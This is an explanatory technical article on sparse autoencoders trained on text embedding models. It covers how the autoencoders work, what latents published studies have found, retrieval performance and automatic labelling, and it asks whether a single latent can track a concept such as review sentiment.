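# Sparse latents in text embedding models and whether single latents track concepts such as sentiment

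## How does a sparse dictionary turn a text embedding into latents?

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a text embedding or vector. Software compares texts by comparing their vectors. For example, a search engine embeds a query and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to it. This works well, but people cannot tell what an individual number stands for, such as the 417th number in the embedding of a hotel review.

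Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to make text embeddings readable. A dictionary is a learned set of directions, usually several thousand, from which each embedding can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of a handful. The embedding can then be written as a list of weights, one per direction and mostly zero, and each entry in the list is a latent. Many latents appear to respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a manner of writing, so a single latent might also track a broader concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on how latents are produced.

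### From text to vector

An embedding model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding text. It then combines the token vectors into one. This step is called pooling, and it differs between models. The Google model described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the token vectors and multiplies the average by a matrix, which yields 3,072 numbers. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models use the last token's vector instead, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*).

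The usual measure for comparing two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their length. The score is convenient for ranking but hard to explain. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high score may reflect paraphrase, a related subject, relevance to a question or mere word overlap, and that the score alone does not show which.

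Contrastive training gives the vectors their arrangement. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and adjust the network until the members of a pair get similar vectors and unrelated texts get dissimilar ones. For a query $q_i$ with partner $p_i$, in a batch that also holds other passages $p_j$, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is in its simplest form

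$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(q_i,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all passages in the batch, including the right one. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that magnifies differences in similarity. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and the query has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.6 with the only other passage, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is close to zero. If the other passage also reached 0.8, the fraction would fall to one half and the loss would rise to 0.69. Many training sets add "hard negatives", passages that resemble the right answer but do not answer the query, because passages that are easy to tell from the right answer soon add almost nothing to the loss.

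The choice of pairs determines what the vectors are good at separating. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Google model trained first on titles and passages from a billion-scale web corpus, then on task-specific data, including synthetic English sets for classifying sentiment and reviews. The title-and-passage pairs probably mainly reward agreement in subject matter, since a title often doesn't show whether its text is favourable. The sentiment sets add some pressure to separate praise from complaint, so a current embedding model may well encode polarity (whether a text is positive or negative). But the loss depends only on angles between whole vectors, so which coordinates encode polarity doesn't affect it.

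### Why one coordinate carries little meaning

Applying the same rotation $R$ to every embedding a model produces would change every coordinate but preserve lengths and dot products, since $(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x\cdot y$. All cosine similarities and the training loss would therefore stay the same, so the loss doesn't favor the original coordinates over the rotated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the corresponding argument for word vectors, using a transformation that the next layer of the network undoes, and calls such a coordinate system a non-privileged basis.

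Gemini Embedding 2 is a partial exception. Its developers apply the loss separately to the first 768 numbers, the first 1,536 and all 3,072, so that users can shorten the vector. The shorter vectors must therefore work on their own. But a rotation within the first 768 coordinates leaves all three losses unchanged, so the losses don't favour any single coordinate among them.

A property of a text can have a direction in the embedding space, which is a fixed pattern across many coordinates. The dot product of the embedding with that direction measures how far the embedding extends along it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes each property as spread over many coordinates of a text embedding, and each coordinate as contributing to many properties.

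A space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but texts differ in far more than 1,024 ways. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a text that has one property will also register faintly along the directions of others, which is called interference. If most properties are absent from most texts, such collisions are rare and interference does little harm.

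Elhage and colleagues built small networks in which this happens. They trained one to compress five artificial properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the directions in this kind of toy network can be perpendicular as long as the network represents no more properties than it has dimensions, but must overlap if it represents more.

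None of this establishes that superposition occurs in a commercial embedding model, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, likewise says that sparse autoencoders rest on the hypothesis that dense vectors are sparse combinations of many meaningful directions. It adds that in the toy setting, common or important properties tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share directions. Strong opinions may be rare in general web text, but nearly every review contains one, so the case for treating polarity as sparse is weaker in a collection of reviews than for, say, mentions of a swimming pool.

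### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Sparse coding of sentence vectors predates current embedding models. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) took 500-dimensional sentence vectors from a small recurrent network and applied k-SVD, a classical algorithm that searches for a dictionary and sparse codes together. Their dictionary had 2,000 directions, or "atoms", and each sentence could use between 15 and 100 of them. On image captions, the sentences that ranked highest on an atom became more alike as the codes became sparser, and at 15 atoms per sentence they were more alike than those ranked highest on an ordinary coordinate. The same method brought no such gain on film dialogue. The sparse codes were also less accurate for classifying film-review sentiment, where a simple classifier got 55.5% right from the 15-atom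 codes and 59.4% from the original vectors.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same job with a small neural network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a language model's internal activations and gave two reasons for preferring it to classical search. First, an SAE scales to billions of training vectors. Second, a more powerful search might find properties that the network under study cannot use, because finding the sparsest code exactly is a computationally intractable problem that a network layer cannot solve.

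The autoencoder takes in a vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, converts it to a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the code. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the equations are

$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

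$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the embedding. This offset typically ends up near the middle of the data. The encoder then multiplies the shifted vector by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which takes its dot product with each of the matrix's $n$ rows. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers each result, and ReLU, the activation function, replaces negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are the activations, one per latent. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then sums the products and adds the offset back.

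The loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fix every direction at length one. Otherwise, training could halve all activations and double all directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

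The L1 penalty makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If the vector extends by an amount $a$ along a single direction of length one, the best activation $z$ minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $z=a-\lambda/2$. Each active latent is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, and any latent with $a$ below $\lambda/2$ is set to zero.

The TopK version avoids it by counting instead of penalising:

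$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest results and sets all others to zero. It uses the same decoder as the ReLU version but no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version for the same number of active latents. It also lets the researcher fix that number in advance. The drawback is that every input gets $k$ latents, whether it is a one-word verdict or a page of detailed complaint.

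In practice, both versions produce activations of zero or more, so one latent cannot use its sign to represent the two poles of a property such as sentiment polarity. Polarity needs either two latents, one for praise and one for complaint, or a single latent whose zero activation can mean either the opposite pole or neutrality.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an embedding has three numbers, the dictionary has five directions, and $k=2$. To keep the arithmetic short, the offset is zero and the encoder's rows are the same as the decoder's directions. This is called tying the weights, and Cunningham and colleagues also do it. The embedding $x=(0.424,\ 0.932,\ 0.460)$ is the sum of 1.0 times direction 1, 0.5 times direction 2 and 0.1 times direction 3, but the autoencoder receives only $x$ as input.

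| Latent | Direction | Dot product with $x$ | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (−0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.64, −0.48, 0.60) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.00, 0.60, −0.80) | 0.19 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.80, 0.00, −0.60) | −0.62 | 0 |

The code is (1.00, 0.50, 0, 0, 0). The decoder computes $\hat{x}=1.00\times(0.60, 0.80, 0.00)+0.50\times(-0.48, 0.36, 0.80)=(0.36,\ 0.98,\ 0.40)$. The squared error is 0.01, less than 1% of $x$'s squared length of 1.26. Single coordinates are hard to read because they can combine contributions from several latents. Here, the second coordinate, 0.98, is the sum of 0.80 from latent 1 and 0.18 from latent 2.

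The recipe for $x$ contains none of direction 4, yet $x$ has a larger dot product with direction 4 than with direction 3, which the recipe does contain. This interference occurs because direction 4 overlaps with direction 1 (their cosine is 0.48), so the large amount of direction 1 in $x$ also raises the dot product with direction 4. With $k=3$, this encoder would switch on latent 4 instead of latent 3, and the squared error would grow from 0.01 to about 0.08. Training reduces such mistakes by adjusting the encoder and the directions together, but it cannot remove all overlap when there are more directions than dimensions.

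With an L1 penalty at $\lambda=0.4$ in place of TopK, the best code for the same vector would be (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0, 0). The same two latents are active, but each is 0.2 too weak, and the squared error is 0.09.

### Width, sparsity and what gets lost

Real dictionaries work the same way but have more rows. The number of latents $n$ is the dictionary's width. O'Neill and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of scientific abstracts, about 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from computer science, with widths from two to nine times the length of the embedding and $k$ between 16 and 128. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded the 1,024 numbers of an embedding from the model E5 to 12,288 latents with $k=32$, using 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. A dictionary has latents only for variation that occurs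 in its training texts, so one trained on astrophysics abstracts is unlikely to have a latent for dirty hotel rooms.

A sparse dictionary can also encode the vectors of individual tokens instead of a finished text embedding. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the token vectors of search models and allowed 16 active latents per token. This gives a text one code per token, and a further pooling step has to combine them.

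TopK keeps only the top $k$ latents for each input. A latent that never ranks among them is called dead, because it has no effect on the reconstruction and gets no training signal that could improve it. In tests on language models, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both measures, only 7% were dead in an autoencoder of 16 million latents. Bricken and colleagues instead reset dead latents to point at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The problem looks manageable for text embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues reported no dead latents at the end of training, and Shin and Kim reported fewer than 1% at the width they chose.

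The standard measure of how much survives the rewriting is explained variance:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\sum_i\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding, so the measure compares the autoencoder with simply returning that average for every text. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no improvement on the average. Shin and Kim obtained 0.914 with 4,096 latents and 0.926 with 12,288, a small gain for tripling the width. O'Neill and colleagues also found small gains from added width, with a doubling at fixed $k$ cutting the error by roughly 8 to 12%.

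An explained variance of 0.926 is high, but it doesn't measure how much of the texts' meaning the code preserves. Squared error gives the most weight to whatever changes the embeddings most. If subject matter changes them a lot and tone only slightly, the code could lose most of the tone and explained variance would barely fall.

### Latents, directions and concepts

Papers on this subject often use "feature" for three different things. One is a latent, which is an entry in the code of a particular autoencoder. Its encoder row determines when it activates, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The latents an autoencoder learns depend on its width, its $k$ and the texts it was trained on.

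The directions that an embedding model uses exist whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. No further layer of the model processes a finished text embedding, so "uses" can only mean that a direction affects similarity scores and whatever else people compute from the vector. Cunningham and colleagues use one symbol for the network's unknown directions and another for the dictionary's learned directions. The aim is for every unknown direction to have a learned one close to it, but nobody can check this directly in a real model because the network's directions are unknown. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks really consist of such directions or whether the decomposition is a convenient description after the fact, although they count the appearance of similar latents in separately trained models in favour of the first view.

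A concept is something that people can name and judge in a text, such as whether the writer is disappointed or whether the text is about a football club. A direction may not correspond to any concept people have. Elhage and colleagues don't define features as whatever humans understand, because a network that predicts protein folding might represent a chemical regularity that no chemist has described. People may also have a concept to which no single direction corresponds.

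The loss is computed from the vector, its reconstruction and the code, with no term for concepts, and training uses no labels or human judgement. There is still reason to expect latents that people can recognise. If texts differ mainly through a modest number of recurring properties, and each text has only a few of them, then a code built on those properties is an efficient way to rebuild the vectors. This argument relies on an assumption about the structure of the data, and a low loss does not confirm it. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$, which could give every possible vector its own latent. It would be maximally sparse and reconstruct every vector perfectly, but reveal no structure in the data.

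Practical dictionaries are far from that extreme, but in them too, an entry that helps encode embeddings economically need not match a single concept. Shin and Kim list one latent that activates on sentences about the football club Ajax, a warship named Ajax and the Trojan War hero Ajax. Using one entry for all three makes sense for reconstruction, since the shared name presumably shifts their embeddings in a similar way. But someone who had seen only the football sentences would have thought the latent was about football.

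## What have dictionaries found in text embedding models?

Since late 2023, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the final embeddings of about a dozen models. Most of the latents they describe track the subject of a text. Others track a name, a particular word or the form of a sentence, and only a few track tone. This pattern comes partly from the embedding models and probably also from the choice of training texts and labelling methods.

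### The dictionaries and their training texts

In an early attempt between December 2023 and February 2024, a researcher at the software company Notion embedded 31 million English sentences with a custom model and trained ReLU autoencoders with 8, 16, 32 or 64 times as many latents as the embedding had dimensions. Only the narrowest gave good results, possibly because the wider ones needed different training settings. The project's gallery includes latents for baking, for French text and for sentences that start with the letter L. The researcher picked these examples by hand, so they show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

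In O'Neill and colleagues' separate dictionaries for astrophysics and computer science, raising the number of active latents, $k$, improved reconstruction much more than widening the dictionary did. With 3,072 latents, each doubling of $k$ cut the error by about a fifth. If the gains from widening continued at the same rate, halving the error that way would take roughly 50 to 300 times as many latents. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) report similar scaling in the workshop paper *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*. They also report higher interpretability scores than for autoencoders trained on the internal activations of language models. The narrow subject matter may explain some of that advantage, since a label such as "X-ray reflection spectra" is easy to check against an abstract.

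Two other groups built dictionaries for search engines, using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with matching search queries. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, worked with embeddings from BGE-base, an open model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their latents carry numbers up to 194,488, which implies a dictionary about 250 times as wide as the embedding is long. They added a second term to the reconstruction loss:

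$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLD}}=\sum_q\sum_{d\in D^+}P(q,d)\,\log\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)},\qquad P(q,d)=\frac{e^{f(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'\in D^+}e^{f(q,d')}}$$

Here $f(q,d)$ is the similarity score of a query and a document, $D^+$ is a set of 16 documents relevant to the query, and the hats mark reconstructed embeddings. $P$ converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For example, if there were only two documents, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their shares would be 0.55 and 0.45. If reconstruction lowered both scores by 0.1, the shares would stay the same and the term would be zero, but if it swapped the scores, the term would rise to about 0.02. Training with the added term therefore favors a dictionary that preserves whatever makes one document match a query better than another. Tone seldom determines which document matches better in a search for facts, so a latent for tone would do little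 to reduce the term.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, used embeddings from the search model SimLM and a variant of TopK called BatchTopK. During training, BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of texts, so $k$ is the average per text. A detailed passage can therefore use more latents than a simple one, which ordinary TopK doesn't allow.

In Shin and Kim's dictionary, the median latent is active on about one Wikipedia sentence in 100,000, or fewer than 40 of the 3.8 million. The average latent is active on far more, about 10,000 sentences (0.26%), because 32 of the 12,288 latents are active on each sentence. A small share of the latents therefore accounts for most of the activations.

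| Study | Embedding model (length) | Training texts | Latents | Active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small (1,536) | 425,000 paper abstracts | 3,072–12,288 | 16–128 | 0.77–0.91 |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE-base (768) | 8.8 million web passages | about 195,000 | 32–128 | reported as mean squared error, 0.00022–0.00011 |
| Park and colleagues | SimLM (768) | 8.8 million web passages, 0.5 million queries | 24,576 | 32–128 on average | 0.81–0.89 |
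| Shin and Kim | E5-large-v2 (1,024) | 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences | 4,096–12,288 | 32 | 0.91–0.93 |

At 32 active latents, the explained variance is 0.81 for web passages, at most 0.85 for paper abstracts and 0.93 for Wikipedia sentences. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differ, but a single sentence probably has less content to encode than a passage. A hotel review covering the room, breakfast and staff is more like a passage, so a dictionary for reviews may need more than 32 active latents to match the figure for sentences.

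More recent work has applied dictionaries to specialised uses. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, trained dictionaries on StackExchange forum texts embedded with the model e5-large. After comparing seven kinds of autoencoder, they chose TopK with 256 active latents because it balanced reconstruction, coherence and search quality well. Bouchacourt and Brison (November 2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, built dictionaries for medical search from 244,600 texts, mostly passages from biomedical articles. They used three embedding models, including Google's Gemini, and between 64 and 256 active latents.

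### What kinds of latent appear

Latents are easier to interpret than an embedding's own coordinates. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that did not activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The language model was right 86% of the time for the dictionary with $k=32$ and 76% for $k=128$, compared with 46% for SimLM's own coordinates. The test covers only the passages with the highest activations, so a latent might still respond to something else at lower values.

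The published latents fall roughly into five kinds, though some could go under more than one.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Topic | X-ray reflection spectra (O'Neill and colleagues); damage from storms (Shin and Kim); kidney stones (Bouchacourt and Brison) |
| Entity | The punk band the Ramones (Shin and Kim); Korea and Seoul (Kang and colleagues) |
| Wording | The number 21 (Shin and Kim); the word "fall" in its various meanings (Park and colleagues) |
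| Syntax and form | Sentences with "there is", introductions to quotations (Shin and Kim); definitions (Park and colleagues) |
| Tone and stance | Humorous writing, criticism of scientific theories (O'Neill and colleagues) |

Most of the published examples of latents track topics. This is true of six of the seven latents that O'Neill and colleagues present as perfectly interpretable, about eight of the fourteen that Shin and Kim name, and nearly all the medical latents that Bouchacourt and Brison describe. These are counts of chosen examples, so they give only a rough idea of what a whole dictionary contains.

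The labelling methods also tend to produce topic labels. Kang and colleagues used Neuron to Graph, which finds the words that activate a latent most and prunes away the surrounding text. A language model then summarised the result, so a typical label is a list of keywords such as "finance, investment, market, companies". A latent for sarcasm would be hard to recognise from such a list. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model read whole abstracts, but told it that the label should be a highly specific concept from the field. The dictionaries were also trained on encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and answers to factual questions. These texts contain little praise or complaint, so the dictionaries would have few latents for tone even if the embedding models encoded tone well.

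Latents for grammatical roles are a harder case, because a sentence embedding would have to record both a word and its role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026) tested this with a list of known concepts, each a word in a particular position, such as "actor" as the subject of the sentence. For each concept, the researchers measured how likely a latent was to activate more strongly on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Ordinary TopK autoencoders scored lower than autoencoders trained with the list, which is unsurprising because ordinary training doesn't use it. A concept someone is looking for may therefore lack a good latent of its own in an ordinary dictionary, even when a supervised dictionary can provide one.

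### Latents that follow a name or a word

Shin and Kim found a latent that activates on the football club Ajax, the warship Ajax and the Greek hero Ajax. They label it polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated meanings. It could also be read as having one meaning, that the text contains the name Ajax, in which case it would track wording quite precisely rather than subject matter.

Other dictionaries contain similar cases. Shin and Kim list a latent that activates on the software Rosetta and on Rosemont Elementary, which have little in common except their first letters. One of Kang and colleagues' latents is labeled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", and it is among the most active on a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, probably because the passage mentions settling matters in court. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astrophysics and computer science dictionaries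 and found ten pairs of latents that point in almost the same direction but have little meaning in common. One pair is "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations".

Finished embeddings retain some information about how words are spelled, even though contrastive training rewards agreement in meaning. A latent labelled "disappointment" might therefore track the word "disappointed" rather than the sentiment. It would then activate on "we were not disappointed" and miss a complaint about cold soup that doesn't use the word.

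Other latents are too broad to be very useful. Park and colleagues found that the most frequently active latents tend to be abstract. On a passage about prices in the 1960s, a latent labelled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had the highest activation of the latents they list. Its value fell to zero when they reweighted the activations to count common latents less. Under their formula, this happens only if a latent is active on practically every passage.

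Cai and colleagues had the same problem and tried to solve it by adding embeddings of generated texts to the training data. For each document, a language model wrote a summary, a statement of the document's possible uses, and a set of questions and answers. For a passage by Marx about surplus value, a dictionary trained without these additions gave "Detailed explanations of concepts" and "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks", while the new dictionary gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit". The new dictionary also had a lower reconstruction error at every sparsity they tried, from 16 to 512 active latents.

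The result suggests that making an implicit property explicit in the training texts helps a dictionary find it. But the surplus-value latent was not active on the embedding of Marx's passage itself. It was active only after a small network had modified that embedding to estimate the embedding of one of the generated texts. The latent therefore describes something that can be inferred from the passage's embedding but that the dictionary did not find there directly.

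### Feature families

Some latents regularly appear together. O'Neill and colleagues call a group of such latents a feature family if it has one general "parent" and several more specific "children". They start with latents whose labels predict activation well and count how often each pair is active on the same abstract. If $A_{ti}$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active on abstract $t$ and 0 otherwise, the count and its normalised version are

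$$C_{ij}=\sum_t A_{ti}A_{tj},\qquad C^{\text{norm}}_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the number of abstracts on which latent $i$ is active. The normalised value is the share of latent $i$'s abstracts on which latent $j$ is active too, and the method ignores shares below 0.1.

In an invented example with three latents, "neural networks" is active on 1,000 abstracts, "image classification" on 200 and "speech recognition" on 100. The neural networks latent is active on 150 of the 200 image classification abstracts (75%) and 80 of the 100 speech recognition abstracts (80%). The two narrower latents are active together on only 5 abstracts, at most 5% of either one's total, so the method drops the link between them.

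The researchers next build a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects the latents without forming a loop. Each link gets an arrow from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. In the example, both arrows start at "neural networks", which gives a family with one parent and two children. The researchers then remove the parents and repeat the process, for three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside the larger ones. Two families count as duplicates if they share more than 60% of their combined members.

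A typical family of latents has five to seven members. One astrophysics family, called "Machine Learning", includes latents for deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. Depending on the dictionary, between 23% and 41% of latents belong to a family that a single description fits well.

The evidence that these families are real hierarchies is weaker. Because the arrows always run from frequent to rare latents, every family has a more frequent latent at the top, whatever the latents mean. O'Neill and colleagues compare how often children are active with their parent to how often they are active with each other. The median ratio is 11 in the smallest astrophysics dictionary, 2.4 in the smallest computer science dictionary and 1.2 in the largest. Frequency alone could produce such ratios, since a parent ten times as frequent as its children would give a ratio of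 about 10 even if all latents were active independently of one another. The ratio would support a hierarchy only if it exceeded what the frequencies predict.

Families of latents still matter in the search for a sentiment latent. If a dictionary trained on review embeddings contained a general latent for complaints and separate ones for rude staff, noise and dirt, each specific latent would miss most complaints, and the general one might respond only weakly to any of them. Tracking polarity would then require several latents.

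### Does a low cosine between directions show that latents are interpretable?

Shin and Kim also offer a geometric argument that their latents represent distinct concepts. They measure how much the decoder directions overlap, which they call decoder orthogonality, and describe their result of 0.0408 as remarkably low. Their main text defines the measure as the mean cosine between pairs of directions, but the formula in their appendix takes the absolute value of each cosine first:

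$$M=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j\right|$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, scaled to length one. The absolute value matters, because the cosines between random directions are as often negative as positive and would average out to zero.

The natural comparison is with directions drawn at random. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. Its average absolute value is therefore

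$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\times 1024}}\approx 0.025$$

The learned directions overlap about 1.6 times as much as random ones. Random directions would give the same value, 0.0408, in a space of only about 380 dimensions. The overlap also rises with dictionary size, from 0.0371 at 4,096 latents to 0.0408 at 12,288, whereas for random directions it would stay the same.

Embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and a dictionary that fits them well will concentrate on those directions. Overlap above the random level is therefore not a defect. But low overlap can't be evidence of interpretability if random directions, which aren't fitted to any text, overlap even less.

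The average is also a poor test for redundant latents. A dictionary of 12,288 latents has about 75 million pairs, so even if every latent had an exact duplicate, the mean would rise by less than 0.0001. Each direction's highest cosine with any other direction would be more useful, and O'Neill and colleagues plot this for their dictionaries. Shin and Kim also label only latents whose average overlap is below a threshold, so their examples come from a subset of the dictionary chosen by a criterion with no clear connection to meaning.

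### Searching with reconstructions and sparse codes

A more practical test is to replace the embeddings in a search engine with their reconstructions, or with the sparse codes themselves, and check whether the engine still finds the right passages. The two MS MARCO studies report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

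| Embedding model | Original | Reconstruction, $k=32$ | Code, $k=32$ | Reconstruction, $k=128$ | Code, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (Kang and colleagues) | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| MiniCPM (Kang and colleagues) | 0.377 | 0.313 | 0.191 | 0.354 | 0.295 |
| SimLM (Park and colleagues) | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.343 | 0.371 | 0.368 |

Reconstructions keep 80 to 83% of the original score with 32 active latents and 90 to 96% with 128. Relevant passages rarely drop out of the results. For SimLM with $k=32$, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results falls only from 98.6% to 96.4%. Reconstructions therefore retrieve mostly the same relevant passages but lose some of the ranking among results. In a collection of reviews, that ranking may well depend partly on polarity, because praise and complaints about the same hotel have the same subject. MS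 MARCO scores can't show whether it does, since most of the queries are requests for facts.

Codes usually do worse than reconstructions because comparing two codes directly treats every pair of latents as unrelated. If a query activates a latent for kidney stones and a passage activates one for kidney disease, the pair adds nothing to the similarity score, whereas the two latents' directions may overlap in the reconstructions. The extra loss term helps considerably here, raising the score of Kang and colleagues' codes for BGE-base from 0.276 to 0.331 at $k=128$.

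Park and colleagues get better results from codes by giving less weight to latents that are active on many passages. This raises the score at $k=32$ from 0.274 to 0.343, which is higher than the score for the reconstructions. The index takes up 0.57 gigabytes, compared with 26 for the original embeddings. However, they tuned the weighting formula on the same queries they use to report these scores. Clavié and colleagues add that the dictionary was trained on the same passages that were searched in the test, and that the results are still well below those of the original embeddings. Their own token-level codes, added up for each text, outperformed the original text embeddings on both of the single-vector models they tested. Sparse codes can therefore retain enough information for good search, at least if tokens are coded before pooling.

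Performance tends to drop further on unfamiliar texts. On other search benchmarks, Kang and colleagues' codes for BGE-base keep 81% of the original score at $k=128$ and 65% at $k=32$, compared with 92% and 75% on MS MARCO. Park and colleagues' reconstructions kept between 83% and 94% of the original score on two medical collections. O'Neill and colleagues did not run such a benchmark but list it as future work.

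Bouchacourt and Brison report sparse codes that beat the original embeddings at retrieval on medical queries like those used in training. BGE-large scores 53.1 with its original embeddings, 57.1 with 64 active latents and 60.5 with 256. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant texts rank near the top of the first ten results. Most of the gain comes from training the dictionary on examples of which passages answer which queries. A similar network with neither sparsity nor those examples did no better than the original embeddings. On five medical collections not used in training, the codes usually did worse than the originals. With Gemini embeddings, for instance, the score on a set of biology questions fell from 32.9 to between 20.6 and 26.4.

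The latents can also help explain why a search fails. One query in the same study was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The code-based search ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. Latents for laboratory work, retinoids and surveillance favoured the acne passage, which used the corresponding words repeatedly, while only a latent for infant health favoured the passage with the answer. That passage named specific blood tests but used neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring", so the laboratory and surveillance latents were inactive on it.

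## How does a latent get its label, and what does the label's score measure?

Language models wrote most of the labels quoted so far. Training doesn't name the latents, and a dictionary with thousands of them is too large for people to label by hand. Researchers at OpenAI proposed automatic labelling in 2023 for the individual units of a language model, and the studies of text embeddings adapted it. Researchers collect the texts on which a latent is most active, ask a language model what the texts have in common, and score the answer.

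### From the strongest texts to a label

The researcher first runs a collection of texts through the embedding model and the autoencoder and sorts the texts by the latent's activation. O'Neill and colleagues keep the top five abstracts, Shin and Kim keep the top 10 to 20 sentences, and the Notion project keeps the top 50 texts. Kang and colleagues extract word patterns from the top 512 documents.

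Such a sample covers less of a latent's behaviour the more often the latent is active. In Shin and Kim's dictionary, 20 sentences are more than half of those that activate the median latent, but only about 0.2% of those that activate the average latent. A latent that tracked polarity in a collection of reviews would be active on a large share of them, so its label would be based on a tiny and extreme sample.

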